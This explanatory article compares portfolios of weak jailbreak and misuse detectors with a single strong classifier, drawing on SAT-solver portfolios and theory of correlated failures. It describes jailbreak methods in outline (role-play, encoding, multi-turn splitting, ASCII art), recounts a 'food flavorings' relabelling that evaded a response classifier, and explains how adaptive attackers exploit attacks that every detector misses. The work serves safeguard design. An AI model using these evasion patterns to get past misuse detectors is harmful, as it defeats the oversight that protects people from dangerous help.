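# Combining different jailbreak and misuse detectors: does a portfolio of weak detectors beat one strong classifier?

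## What jailbreak and misuse detectors do, and the case for combining them

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give harmful help that it would otherwise refuse. Companies train their models to refuse requests for a computer worm or a dangerous toxin, and this usually works when people simply ask. It works less well when someone wraps the request in a role-play, encodes it, translates it into a language the model handles poorly, or leads up to it over many harmless-looking messages. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this weakness as Google DeepMind's reason for monitoring its Gemini models in use.

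A detector is any component that reads a prompt, a response, an action or a model's internal state and flags misuse. Developers rarely rely on just one. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), a review for policymakers, calls the prevailing strategy defence-in-depth, which means layering safeguards so that the failure of any one does limited damage. The detectors and other safeguards around one model form a stack.

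Misuse includes more than jailbreaking, because models also answer some harmful requests that aren't disguised. Harmless questions can also be written like jailbreaks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 detectors, labels such questions harmless to measure whether a detector picks up harmful intent or only odd form. Intent can be hard to infer from text, since someone defending a network may type the same sentence as someone attacking it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats writing a security patch as always harmless and stealing credentials as always harmful, but scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is harmful.

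### Where a detector can sit

A detector that checks the prompt can stop a request before the model spends any computation on an answer, but it has only the request to examine. A detector that checks the response can examine the answer itself, but has to wait for it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes the safeguards around the company's Claude models, reports an attack that gets past a response detector. Attackers told the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the response looked innocent to anyone who had not read the prompt. Anthropic then built a classifier that reads the whole exchange.

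A detector can also read the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally for each word or word fragment. Since the model computes these anyway, reading them takes little extra compute, and the detector can flag a response while the model is still writing it. When a model works as an agent, running commands and calling software tools, a detector can inspect a proposed action before it takes effect.

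The broadest detectors examine an account's history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, describes users who split a harmful project into permissible steps across sessions, accounts and tools, so that no single message reveals them. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI reviews it in more depth and may restrict or ban it.

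### The main kinds of detector

Text rules look for keywords or patterns. Likelihood filters use a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and flag improbable strings such as the gibberish endings that some attack programs add to a request. Both take little computation but catch a narrow range of attacks. In tests from *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, a likelihood filter stopped 38% of the prompts from an attack that adds gibberish endings and none from eight other attacks.

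Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models, often small ones, that classify prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Developers usually train them for the task, but a general model such as GPT or Claude can act as a judge without special training if it is given the text and an instruction to classify it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard falls between the two because it reasons from whatever written policy the operator supplies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says that a dedicated classifier may do better on complex risks, and that the model is too slow and costly to run on all content. OpenAI itself uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal equivalent checks.

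Probes are small classifiers that read the activations of the model they protect. Alfano and colleagues built one with about 350,000 trainable parameters, far fewer than any modern language model has. In their test with 64 simultaneous users, it lowered the model's output speed by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost of the service.

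The last kind tests whether a response changes when the prompt is altered slightly. SmoothLLM, the standard example, makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and takes a vote. These changes tend to disable a finely tuned attack string without changing the meaning of an ordinary request. The method works against attacks that depend on exact characters but can backfire against others. In the same *SoK* tests, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the gibberish-ending attack from 13% to 2%, yet the average success rate over all nine attacks rose from 23.7% to 30.3%.

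### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

Many detectors give a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Suppose an operator tries a detector on 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 100 (false alarms) | 9,900 | 10,000 |

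The detector misses 20 of the 100 harmful prompts, a miss rate of 20%, and flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 100 false alarms outnumber the 80 harmful prompts caught because there are far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If the operator lowers the threshold, misses might fall to 10 while false alarms rise to 500.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In BELLS-O's jailbreak tests, the commercial detector Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. Many of those prompts were harmless requests wrapped in jailbreak techniques, so the false-alarm rate would be lower on everyday traffic. Still, the detector did little to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in these tests.

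Researchers usually set each detector's threshold on harmless text before comparing what the detectors miss. Alfano and colleagues set thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. Their probe then caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a general language model reading the text caught 72.7%. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set each adjustable detector to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. They also found that a threshold that blocks 1% of one harmless collection may block a different share of another.

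Two further measures describe the whole system. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that obtain harmful help. If the model refuses 12 of the 20 missed prompts in the table, 8 attacks succeed and the rate is 8%. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a detector blocks or the model refuses. If the operator blocks everything flagged, all 100 false alarms become false refusals. If the model also refuses another 50 harmless requests on its own, the total is 150, or 1.5%.

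Reported refusal rates for harmless requests depend heavily on which requests are counted. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on Anthropic's newer system, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra's biological safeguards for OpenAI, found that they let through 95.3% of benign requests and refused the other 4.7%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also warns users that the model's safeguards may interrupt work with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

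A detector can stop many attack prompts and still barely reduce the number of attacks that succeed. Averaged over the nine attacks in *SoK*, an early version of Llama Guard that screened prompts stopped about 30% of the attack prompts but lowered the attack success rate only from 23.7% to 22.7%, presumably because the model would have refused most of those prompts anyway. A detector's marginal contribution, meaning what the system gains from adding it, depends on what the rest of the system already stops. Newer guard models did better in the same tests, and the best of them lowered the rate to 13.5%.

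### One strong classifier or several weaker ones

A portfolio is a set of methods chosen because they succeed on different cases. In automated reasoning, a portfolio of specialised solvers often solves more problems than the best single solver, and the same may be true of detectors. The question is whether a set of weaker but different detectors misses fewer harmful cases than one stronger classifier at the same false-alarm rate and cost.

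The detector in the table, with 20 misses and 100 false alarms, can serve as the strong classifier. The alternative is a pair of detectors that each cost half as much and miss 40 of the 100 harmful prompts, with thresholds strict enough that together they flag no more than 100 harmless ones. The operator blocks a prompt if either detector flags it, so a harmful prompt gets through only when both miss it. That could be 40 prompts, if the two miss exactly the same ones, or none, if they never miss the same one. If the misses are unrelated, about 16 get through (40% of 40%), slightly fewer than the strong classifier's 20. A modest tendency to miss the same prompts, called a miss correlation, is enough to make the pair worse than the strong classifier. Testing each detector separately doesn't show how much their misses overlap.

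The conditions about false alarms and cost matter because, when any one flag is enough to block a prompt, adding a detector can never increase the number of misses on a given set of prompts. A larger portfolio will therefore always look at least as good if we ignore the harmless requests it blocks and the cost of running it.

The case for a portfolio is that detectors that work differently should miss different attacks. A likelihood filter catches gibberish but misses fluent deception, while a guard model that has learned the meaning of harmful requests may have the opposite weakness. Some direct evidence supports this. Anthropic found that its probe and its external classifier each caught things the other could not. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model. This cascade made fewer errors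 than either the probe or the model alone, though the error bars were wide, and it cost a small fraction of what running the model on everything would. For biological misuse, OpenAI trains its model's refusals separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards".

However, a better classifier may already catch everything that the weaker ones would add. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that capable general models with very simple prompts consistently beat specialised commercial detectors, and recommended building supervision directly on strong models. Anthropic also got better results by replacing separate prompt and response classifiers with a single exchange classifier. This more than halved successful jailbreaks in tests with human attackers, but used 50% more computation. The exchange classifier did better because it took the prompt and response together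 as input, and the link between them revealed the attack.

Some cases are also hard for nearly every detector. In BELLS-O, 17 of 19 detectors caught fewer than half of the harmful requests drawn as ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters), and the other two also flagged most harmless ASCII art. An operator could combine a dozen of the 17 and still detect these requests poorly.

BELLS-O also suggests that no single classifier is strongest at every task. Specialised guard models matched the best general models at spotting plainly harmful content. General models did better on jailbreaks overall once false alarms were counted, and two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the material that a model reads. These results are mildly encouraging for portfolios, but the benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss the same prompts,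 which averages by task do not show. Alotaibi and Ahmed observe that the literature on language-model security recommends stacking, but infers from differences in mechanism that failures will differ, without measuring whether they do.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Evidence on this question comes from benchmarks, measurements of which inputs several detectors all miss, attacks that researchers optimise against a known stack of defences, red-team exercises in which people try to break a system, and records of deployed products. Older fields with redundant safeguards, such as antivirus software, offer comparisons. These sources differ most in whether the attacks are fixed in advance or come from an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defences.

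Fixed attacks are easy to run and compare, but they make detectors look more effective than they are. *HarmBench* (2024), an early benchmark for attacks on language models, left filters out of its main comparison because a fair test of a filter needs attacks built against that filter, while ready-made attacks are better suited to measuring how well a model's own refusals hold. BELLS-O does test filters, but with ready-made attacks, and it excludes attacks that a program refines by trial and error against a target. In the Gemini work, probes that performed well on prepared test sets did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

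Adaptive tests can also mislead, as Alotaibi and Ahmed explain. Suppose researchers attack a likelihood filter and a guard model separately and get the same harmful request past both, using a different prompt for each. This shows that an attacker can get the request past either defence alone, but it doesn't show whether any single prompt would get past both together.

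## Solver portfolios in automated reasoning and what carries over to detection

In automated reasoning, computer scientists build programs that solve logical problems and prove theorems. Since the 1990s they have entered portfolios of these programs against single programs in public competitions, so there are good figures on when a portfolio wins and by how much.

### Why different solvers win on different problems

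Many of these figures concern the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The input is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B is true" and "A and C are not both true". A SAT solver must find values that meet every condition, or show that no such values exist. Engineers can translate many planning, scheduling and verification problems into this form. With 100 variables there are about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations, far too many to try one by one.

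A typical solver therefore sets one variable, works out the consequences, sets another, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. A bad early choice can waste a lot of time, because the solver may have to search everything that follows from it before undoing it. Solvers choose the next variable using rules of thumb called heuristics, and one that works well on one kind of problem can do very badly on another. Local search solvers instead start with arbitrary values for all the variables and keep changing some of them to reduce the number of violated conditions. They can find solutions very quickly but can't prove that none exist.

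Theorem provers have a similar difficulty. A prover such as Vampire starts from a set of axioms and the negation of the statement it is trying to prove, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction, which proves the statement. The possible consequences multiply so fast that success depends on which ones the prover examines first. According to *The Vampire Diary* (2025), an overview of the system, more than 200 options control Vampire's behaviour, which is so chaotic that even experts often guess wrong about which settings will work well.

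The differences between solvers are large. Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2011), in *SATzilla*, ran seven SAT solvers on problems from past competitions, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem. A program generates the "random" problems, people construct the "handmade" ones, and the "industrial" ones come from applications. Here are the results for four of the solvers, as shares of the problems that at least one of the seven could solve:

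| Solver | Random | Handmade | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|
| March_dl04 | 85% | 80% | 42% |
| Kcnfs06 | 81% | 33% | 13% |
| Rsat 1.03 | 62% | 72% | 81% |
| Eureka | 40% | 59% | 84% |

March_dl04 had the best overall record, yet it solved only half as many industrial problems as Eureka.

### From running solvers side by side to choosing among them

*An Economics Approach to Hard Computational Problems* (Huberman, Lukose and Hogg, 1997) introduced the term "algorithm portfolio" for running several algorithms in parallel, each with a share of the processor's time. The idea comes from the economics of risk, where investors hold different assets because the assets are unlikely to all do badly at once.

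Running two solvers together can be faster on average than running either alone if they are slow on different problems. Suppose solver A needs 1 minute for half of all problems and 100 minutes for the other half, while solver B needs 100 minutes for the first half and 1 minute for the second. Each averages 50.5 minutes. If both run at half speed on one processor and the user takes whichever answer comes first, every problem takes 2 minutes. But if A and B are slow on the same problems, the average rises to 101 minutes, twice as long as using either alone.

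In *Algorithm Portfolio Design* (2013), first presented in 1997, Gomes and Selman examined when combining search methods helps. Their test problem was to complete a square grid so that no symbol appears twice in any row or column. On many versions of the problem, one of their four methods was better than the others at every time limit, so combining them did not help. On an empty 20-by-20 grid, however, one method was more likely to finish very quickly and another did better on longer runs. The best portfolio then depended on the number of processors. With two processors, it was two copies of the method that did better on longer runs. With 20, it was 20 copies of the quick method, since at least one was likely to finish early. With five, a mixture lowered the expected run time but made it slightly more variable. Their 2001 article *Algorithm portfolios* also covered logistics scheduling.

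The alternative to running every solver is to choose one for each problem. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, traces this approach to a 1976 paper by John Rice. The developer measures features of each problem, records how every solver performs on a sample of problems, and learns a rule for choosing a solver from those features. Kotthoff warns that there is little hope of learning a good rule if the sample is unrepresentative.

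Choosing the right solver for each problem can make even slow solvers useful. In *A Portfolio Approach to Algorithm Selection* (2003), Leyton-Brown, Nudelman and colleagues combined the commercial solver CPLEX with two older programs that were much slower on average. They used the portfolio to find the winning bids in auctions where people bid on bundles of goods. A statistical model predicted each program's running time, and the portfolio ran the one with the lowest prediction. The portfolio was more than three times as fast as CPLEX alone. Most of its wrong choices were between programs with similar running times, so they added little time.

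SATzilla applies this method to SAT. Its developers first run every candidate solver on training problems and fit a model of each one's running time. Given a new problem, SATzilla then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs two pre-solvers for a few seconds to clear the easy cases. In the 2007 version for random problems, March_dl04 solved 47.8% of them within 5 seconds, and a local search solver called SAPS solved 28.8% of the rest within 2 more. The developers chose SAPS because its running times were almost uncorrelated with those of March_dl04.
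2. It computes 48 features, including the number of variables, the number of conditions, and how much progress short trial searches make. This usually takes a few seconds. If it takes more than a minute, a fixed backup solver takes over.
3. It predicts each solver's running time from the features.
4. It runs the solver with the lowest prediction. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

At the 2007 SAT Competition, which had more than 30 entrants, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals, one silver and one bronze. In the developers' own tests on all three kinds of problem together, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds, compared with 389 for its best component, March_dl04, and solved 20% more problems. Adding solvers did not always help, because SATzilla chooses between them using imperfect predictions, and each extra solver is another chance to choose badly. Xu and colleagues kept only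 three of the seven solvers in the version for random problems.

### The virtual best solver and marginal contribution

In 2012, Xu, Hutter and colleagues studied how much each solver contributes to a portfolio. Their paper, *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, uses three measures that also apply to detectors. The single best solver is the one with the best overall record. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical program that always picks the fastest solver for each problem. It solves every problem that any member can solve, so no selection method can do better. The third measure, marginal contribution, is the portfolio's performance with a solver minus its performance without it.

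Take three invented solvers and 100 problems:

| Solver | Problems it solves | Total | Portfolio without it | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–70 | 70 | 88 | 2 |
| B | 3–70 | 68 | 90 | 0 |
| C | 81–100 | 20 | 70 | 20 |

A is the single best solver, with 70 problems solved, and the virtual best solver would solve 90. Removing A would lower the portfolio's total by only two, because B solves nearly all the same problems. Removing C would lower it by 20, even though C solves by far the fewest problems.

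Real solvers show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues built new SATzilla portfolios from the ordinary solvers in the 2011 SAT Competition, training on nine tenths of the problems and testing on the remaining tenth in rotation. These are the shares of all competition problems solved:

| Category | Best component solver | SATzilla 2011 | Virtual best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application (industrial) | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
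| Crafted (handmade) | 49.7% | 66.0% | 76.3% |
| Random | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.2% |

In the crafted category, the largest contributor was a solver called Sol, which had ranked 11th of 24. Without it, the portfolio would have lost 8.1% of the solvable problems. In the application category, the portfolio would have lost only 0.4%, a single problem, without the competition winner, Glucose2. The largest contribution there, 1.6%, came from a solver that had ranked ninth of 26. Differences of a few problems are weak evidence about any particular solver, but the ranking was clearly a poor guide to how much a solver contributed to the portfolio. The two did agree in the random category, where the best solver, Sparrow, was also the largest contributor, at 4.9%.

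How often a portfolio uses a solver can be just as misleading. In the random category, the pre-solver EagleUP accounted for 51.3% of the problems, but its marginal contribution was only 2.2% because other local search solvers could solve nearly all of them.

The portfolio gained least in the application category, where it beat the best component solver by 3.6 percentage points. Many of the solvers in that category shared the design of an earlier program, MiniSAT, and their running times were strongly correlated. Combining guard models may well gain little too if they are trained on similar data from similar base models.

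*A portfolio-based analysis method for competition results* (Dang, 2022) found much the same in the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for solvers of more general constraint problems. In one track of the 2021 contest, the gold medallist, OR-Tools, reached 49.8% of the score of all the participants combined. The best solver to add was Yuck, which had ranked second to last and raised the figure to 62.0%. Adding a third solver raised it to 75.6%.

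Marginal contribution also has a weakness, which solver B illustrates. Two nearly identical solvers each score close to zero because either can replace the other. In the 2011 study, two versions of a solver called March contributed 0.0% and 0.2% separately, but 4.0% when removed as a pair. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios* (Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2016) proposes a measure from game theory, the Shapley value, which averages a solver's marginal contribution over all the subsets it could join. When performance is just the number of problems solved, the Shapley value divides the credit for each problem equally among the solvers that solve it. In the invented example, A would get 36, B 34 and C 20. The Shapley value gives solvers fairer credit for the problems they solve, while an operator can use marginal contribution to see what would happen if one solver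 were missing.

### Strategy schedules in theorem provers

A single theorem prover can be a portfolio of strategies. A strategy is one setting of all the prover's options, and a schedule is a list of strategies with a time limit for each. In 1997 the prover Gandalf unexpectedly won a division of CASC, the main theorem-proving competition, partly because it ran several strategies in turn. Schedules have since become standard, and *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction* (Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda, 2024) describes how the developers of the prover Vampire build theirs.

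The search program picks a problem that no known strategy solves and tries random settings until one works. It then adjusts those settings to solve that problem faster and runs the resulting strategy on the whole collection. Once there are enough strategies, a second program builds the schedule by repeatedly adding whichever slice of running time solves the most new problems per extra second.

Bártek and colleagues ran this search for 20 days on 7,866 problems and found 1,096 strategies, many of them very weak on their own. With about two minutes per problem, Vampire's default strategy solved 4,264 problems and the best schedule solved 6,449. A schedule given eight times as long used 577 strategies and solved 6,789 problems, close to the 6,796 that at least one strategy had solved. *A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024) reports a similar comparison for a version of the prover that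 handles a richer logic. At the shortest time limit, a schedule solved 2,067 problems and one good strategy solved 1,811. At the longest limit with figures for both, the schedule solved 2,642 and the single strategy solved 2,094.

By September 2026, machine learning had greatly improved single strategies. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026) trained a neural network to rank the intermediate statements that Vampire examines, and tested it on 15,500 problems from the standard TPTP library. The best ordinary strategy solved 9,265 problems in about 12 seconds each. Five complementary ordinary strategies together solved 10,719, using five times as much computing. A single strategy with neural guidance solved more than all five combined, at 11,264 problems.

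The best single strategy still solved fewer problems than the virtual best. Two long searches, one with neural guidance and one without, found 813 strategies that together solved 13,247 problems. In the five-strategy test, the best strategy with neural guidance therefore solved about 85% of the problems Vampire is known to be able to solve, and the best without it solved 73%. These percentages slightly overstate the gap between the best single strategy and the virtual best, because some strategies in the larger collection had twice as long to run.

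Schedules that share the same 12 seconds give a fairer comparison:

| What runs for about 12 seconds per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Schedule of ordinary strategies | 67.8% |
| Best single strategy with neural guidance | 72.7% |
| Schedule of both ordinary and guided strategies | 76.1% |

With equal computation, one strong strategy beat a portfolio of weaker ones, and a portfolio that included strong members beat both. Chvalovský and colleagues trained the networks and built the schedules on the same problems they used for this test, so all the figures for guided strategies and schedules are somewhat inflated. Still, this test is the closest comparison in automated reasoning to the choice between one strong classifier and several weaker detectors.

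The neural guidance also made the strategies more alike. Without guidance, adding four strategies to the best one increased the number of problems solved by 15.7%, but with guidance the increase was only 8.4%. The network replaces the normal rules for choosing which statement to examine next, so strategies that had differed mainly in those rules became much more similar. The only strategy that began by discarding axioms that looked irrelevant remained useful. It solved the fewest problems of the five, but with guidance it added 338 that the three strategies before it had missed.

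The guided strategies were much less effective on unfamiliar problems. Networks trained on one collection of problems generally did worse on the other three than Vampire's unguided default strategy. The only exception was a network trained on TPTP, which helped on a collection that partly overlapped with TPTP. When Chvalovský and colleagues trained one network on all four collections, it performed nearly as well on each as a network trained specifically for that collection. Broader training removed the weakness in this case, but only for kinds of problem that the developers already had.

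### Where the analogy with detectors fails

Anyone can check a solver's answer. If a SAT solver finds values for the variables, a simple program can confirm that they meet every condition, and another program can verify each step of a prover's proof. A solver that fails usually just runs out of time. Some of Vampire's strategies can miss a proof, but when one of these finds nothing, Vampire reports "unknown" rather than that no proof exists. A portfolio can therefore accept the first answer that arrives, and adding a bad solver wastes time but doesn't introduce errors. Dang notes that with enough processors, running all the solvers at once matches the virtual best solver.

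Detectors offer no such guarantee. If one detector flags a prompt and another doesn't, their verdicts don't show which is right. An operator who blocks every prompt that any detector flags catches everything the individual detectors catch, but also gets all their false alarms. Running every detector therefore doesn't give the operator the equivalent of the virtual best solver, which would follow whichever detector is right about each prompt.

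False positives add up across detectors, which severely limits the size of a portfolio. Vampire can use 577 strategies because one that solves a single extra problem is worth a short slice of time. If 577 detectors each flagged a different 0.1% of harmless prompts, they would block more than half of all harmless prompts. A cascade can help by having a stronger model review the flags, but that model may also mistakenly clear an attack that a weaker detector had caught.

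A detector's failures are also harder to notice than a solver's. When a solver runs out of time, its developers know which problem it failed on, and the search for new Vampire strategies depends on a list of these unsolved problems. A missed jailbreak looks like an ordinary request that the system allowed. Leyton-Brown and colleagues recommend designing new algorithms for the problems on which the current portfolio performs poorly. Detector developers can do this only for attacks they have already identified, for example in a labelled test set or a red-team exercise.

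Solvers also face no adaptive attackers, since a scheduling problem doesn't change when someone writes a better solver. A solver portfolio that fails on a kind of problem making up 2% of its workload loses only that 2%, but an attacker who discovers that a stack of detectors misses a kind of attack can use that attack every time, even if it makes up only 2% of a benchmark.

Leyton-Brown and colleagues took two easy families of auction problems and automatically searched within them for cases that would be hard for their portfolio of solvers. In one family they found problems 100 times harder than any they had seen before, and in the other, 50 times harder. The average running time on the new sets was longer than the maximum on the original ones. The portfolio's good average was a poor guide to its worst cases, which are the ones an attacker looks for.

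Portfolios can lose their advantage even without an adversary. Nikolić, Marić and Janičić (2011), in *Simple Algorithm Portfolio for SAT*, tested several on the 1,143 problems of the 2009 SAT Competition. The solver with the best record on the training problems solved 355, SATzilla solved 635, and the virtual best solver, which uses the best component solver for each problem, would have solved 816. But on the industrial problems that had not appeared in earlier contests, the single solver came first with 82, ahead of three simpler portfolios with 79 or 80 and SATzilla with 70. The virtual best solver would have solved 90, so the portfolios chose the wrong solver for some problems, probably because the training problems were not representative. An operator who uses a prompt's features to choose a single guard model for it runs the same risk, and there the attacker writes the prompt that determines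 the choice.

A solver portfolio mainly uses more computing time or more processors. When a detector uses as little compute as a probe, the harmless requests it blocks may matter far more. Vampire's schedules are built to solve the most new problems per extra second. A similar rule for detectors needs to measure new harmful requests caught per additional harmless request blocked.

### What carries over to choosing detectors

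Choosing portfolio members by marginal contribution requires only a labelled set of cases, a record of which detectors catch which cases, and a fixed false-alarm rate for the whole portfolio. It does not depend on checkable answers or passive opponents.

Suppose a strong classifier misses 20 of 100 attacks and the operator is considering a second detector. Detector X catches 75 of the 100 attacks but only 2 of those 20. Detector Y catches just 15, including 9 of the 20. To make room for the second detector's false alarms, the operator has to raise the classifier's threshold, which causes it to miss 3 more attacks. If neither X nor Y catches those 3, the classifier and X together miss 21 attacks, one more than the classifier alone. The classifier and Y miss 14. A ranking by individual detection rate would have favoured X. (These numbers are invented, but Sol and Yuck played the part of Y in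 real competitions.)

Before building a portfolio, the operator can run the candidate detectors on the inputs the classifier missed. If they catch none, no combination will help. Gomes and Selman likewise found that a portfolio did not help when one search method was better at every time limit.

A member's contribution may not last, because it depends on the rest of the portfolio. Vampire's third strategy added 298 problems to those solved by the first two, but only 98 after all three had received neural guidance. Similarly, a detector that catches what the current classifier misses may become redundant when the classifier is upgraded, or more valuable if the upgrade doesn't cover the detector's speciality. The two March solvers illustrate a risk in removing members. If two guard models are nearly interchangeable, removing either one will seem harmless, but an operator who therefore removes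 both could lose a great deal.

The whole set also needs testing on attacks that weren't used to choose it. When Bártek and colleagues built half-minute schedules from 80% of their problems and tested them on the other 20%, the number solved fell from 5,986 to 5,616, scaled to the full collection. Changing the selection rule to favour longer slices that solved more problems at once raised the number to 5,704. Giving some credit for solving a problem a second time also helped slightly. Both changes make it less likely that a strategy is selected because of a few training problems. Detectors need the same caution, because a specialist that catches five otherwise missed attacks in a test set may have learned something general about them or may have matched those five by luck.

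## Theory: how often several detectors miss the same case

The number of harmful prompts that get past two detectors depends on how much their misses overlap, and testing each detector separately doesn't measure that overlap. Engineers faced the same problem decades ago with backup pumps and duplicated flight-control software, and they worked out most of the mathematics that applies to detectors.

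### The joint miss rate of two detectors

Suppose both detectors check the same randomly chosen harmful prompt. Let A be 1 if the first detector misses it and 0 otherwise, and let B be the same for the second detector. The average of A is the first detector's miss rate, p₁, and the average of B is the second's, p₂. AB is 1 only when both detectors miss, so the average of AB is the joint miss rate.

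The covariance of A and B is the average of AB minus the product of their separate averages. It follows that:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + covariance of A and B

The miss correlation, φ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. Since A is always 0 or 1, it equals its own square, so its variance is p₁ − p₁², which is p₁(1 − p₁). The same goes for B. Writing the covariance as φ times the two standard deviations gives:

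joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the product of the two miss rates, which equals the probability that both detectors miss only when φ is 0. The formula holds for any two detectors that judge the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed safeguards often run in sequence, and one that rewrites the prompt changes the next one's input.

For two detectors that each miss 10% of harmful prompts, the square root is 0.09. If their misses are uncorrelated, they both miss 1% of harmful prompts. If φ is 0.43, they both miss 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09, or about 4.9%. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) found this median φ for pairs of language models judging an agent's actions, under a strict definition of a miss. When the first detector misses a prompt, the second also misses it about 49% of the time, compared with 10% for harmful prompts in general.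 Adding the second detector therefore cuts misses by roughly half, while multiplying the miss rates would have predicted a 90% cut.

Correlation matters even more when misses are rare, so multiplying miss rates is more misleading for better detectors. With φ at 0.1, two detectors that each miss 10% of cases both miss 1.9% of them, which is 1.9 times the 1% expected if misses were independent. Two detectors that each miss 1% both miss 0.11%, about 11 times the expected 0.01%.

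### When one classifier does better

Now compare the pair with a single classifier that misses a share s of harmful prompts. The pair does better as long as its joint miss rate is below s. Setting the two equal and solving for φ gives the break-even correlation:

φ* = (s − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If the classifier misses 3% and each member of the pair misses 10%, φ* is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.22. The pair loses once φ exceeds that. Here is the break-even point for the same pair against other classifiers:

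| Classifier's miss rate | Break-even φ |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.06 |
| 1% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.11 |
| 3% | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 1 |

To beat a classifier that misses less than 1%, the pair's misses must be negatively correlated, meaning that each detector tends to catch what the other misses. Even if the two detectors never miss the same prompt, φ is only −0.11, because most prompts are caught by both.

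The break-even φ is 0.17 in the example near the start, which compares two detectors that each miss 40% with one classifier that misses 20%.

The comparison is fair only if the pair and the classifier flag the same share of harmless prompts. Suppose each member of the pair flags 1% of them. If these are different prompts and one flag is enough to block, the pair blocks 2%, so the operator should set the classifier's threshold to flag 2% as well. If this lowers the classifier's miss rate from 3% to 2%, the break-even φ falls from 0.22 to 0.11. Alternatively, the operator can make both members of the pair flag fewer prompts, but then their miss rates p₁ and p₂ rise and have to be measured again.

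A favourable result today may not last as the detectors improve. In 1997 the software researcher Hatton argued that several programs of ordinary quality would together be more reliable than one program that received all the development effort, and that their advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this against data from two experiments. In one, the advantage of a majority vote among three programs tended to grow with the programs' quality, but in the other it tended to shrink. They concluded that it is very hard to predict which will happen. These results are a reason to measure φ again after an upgrade, but they do not show that upgrades usually raise it, because neither experiment was designed to answer the question.

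### Why separately built systems fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proves that programs written by different teams, without shared data or ideas, have correlated failures whenever some inputs are harder than others. Two detectors built separately may therefore have correlated misses too.

They treated each team's program as a random draw from the population of all programs that teams might write to the same specification. They defined θ(x) as the share of this population that fails on input x. For detectors, the population could be all the guard models that different teams might train for the same task, and θ(x) would be the chance that one of them misses case x. This defines precisely how difficult a case is for one kind of detector.

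Suppose an operator picks two detectors from this population independently. For a given case, the chance that both miss is θ(x) times θ(x). Averaging over all cases, and writing E for an average and Var for a variance, gives:

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average miss rate of a single detector, so E[θ]² is the rate at which two detectors would both miss a case if their misses were independent. The variance of θ is zero if all cases are equally hard and positive otherwise. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes the detectors miss the same cases more often than they would if their misses were independent.

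For example, let half of all cases have θ = 0.02 and the other half θ = 0.18. A typical detector then misses 10% of all cases. Two detectors both miss 0.04% of the easy cases and 3.24% of the hard ones, which averages to 1.64%, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Once the first detector has missed a case, there is a 90% chance that the case came from the hard half, so the second detector's chance of missing it rises from 10% to 16.4%. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of flight-control software, where a landing in severe wind shear is harder for every programming team to handle correctly than level flight in perfect weather.

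The correlation in this example is only 0.07, but differences in difficulty can produce much higher values. If detectors always catch the same 80% of cases and have a 50% chance of missing each of the rest, each still misses 10% on average, but two of them jointly miss 5%. The correlation φ is then 0.44, about as high as for Yang's judges. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that two detectors share training data or a design flaw. Buying the second guard model from a different company may also not help much if the same prompts are hard for both companies' models.

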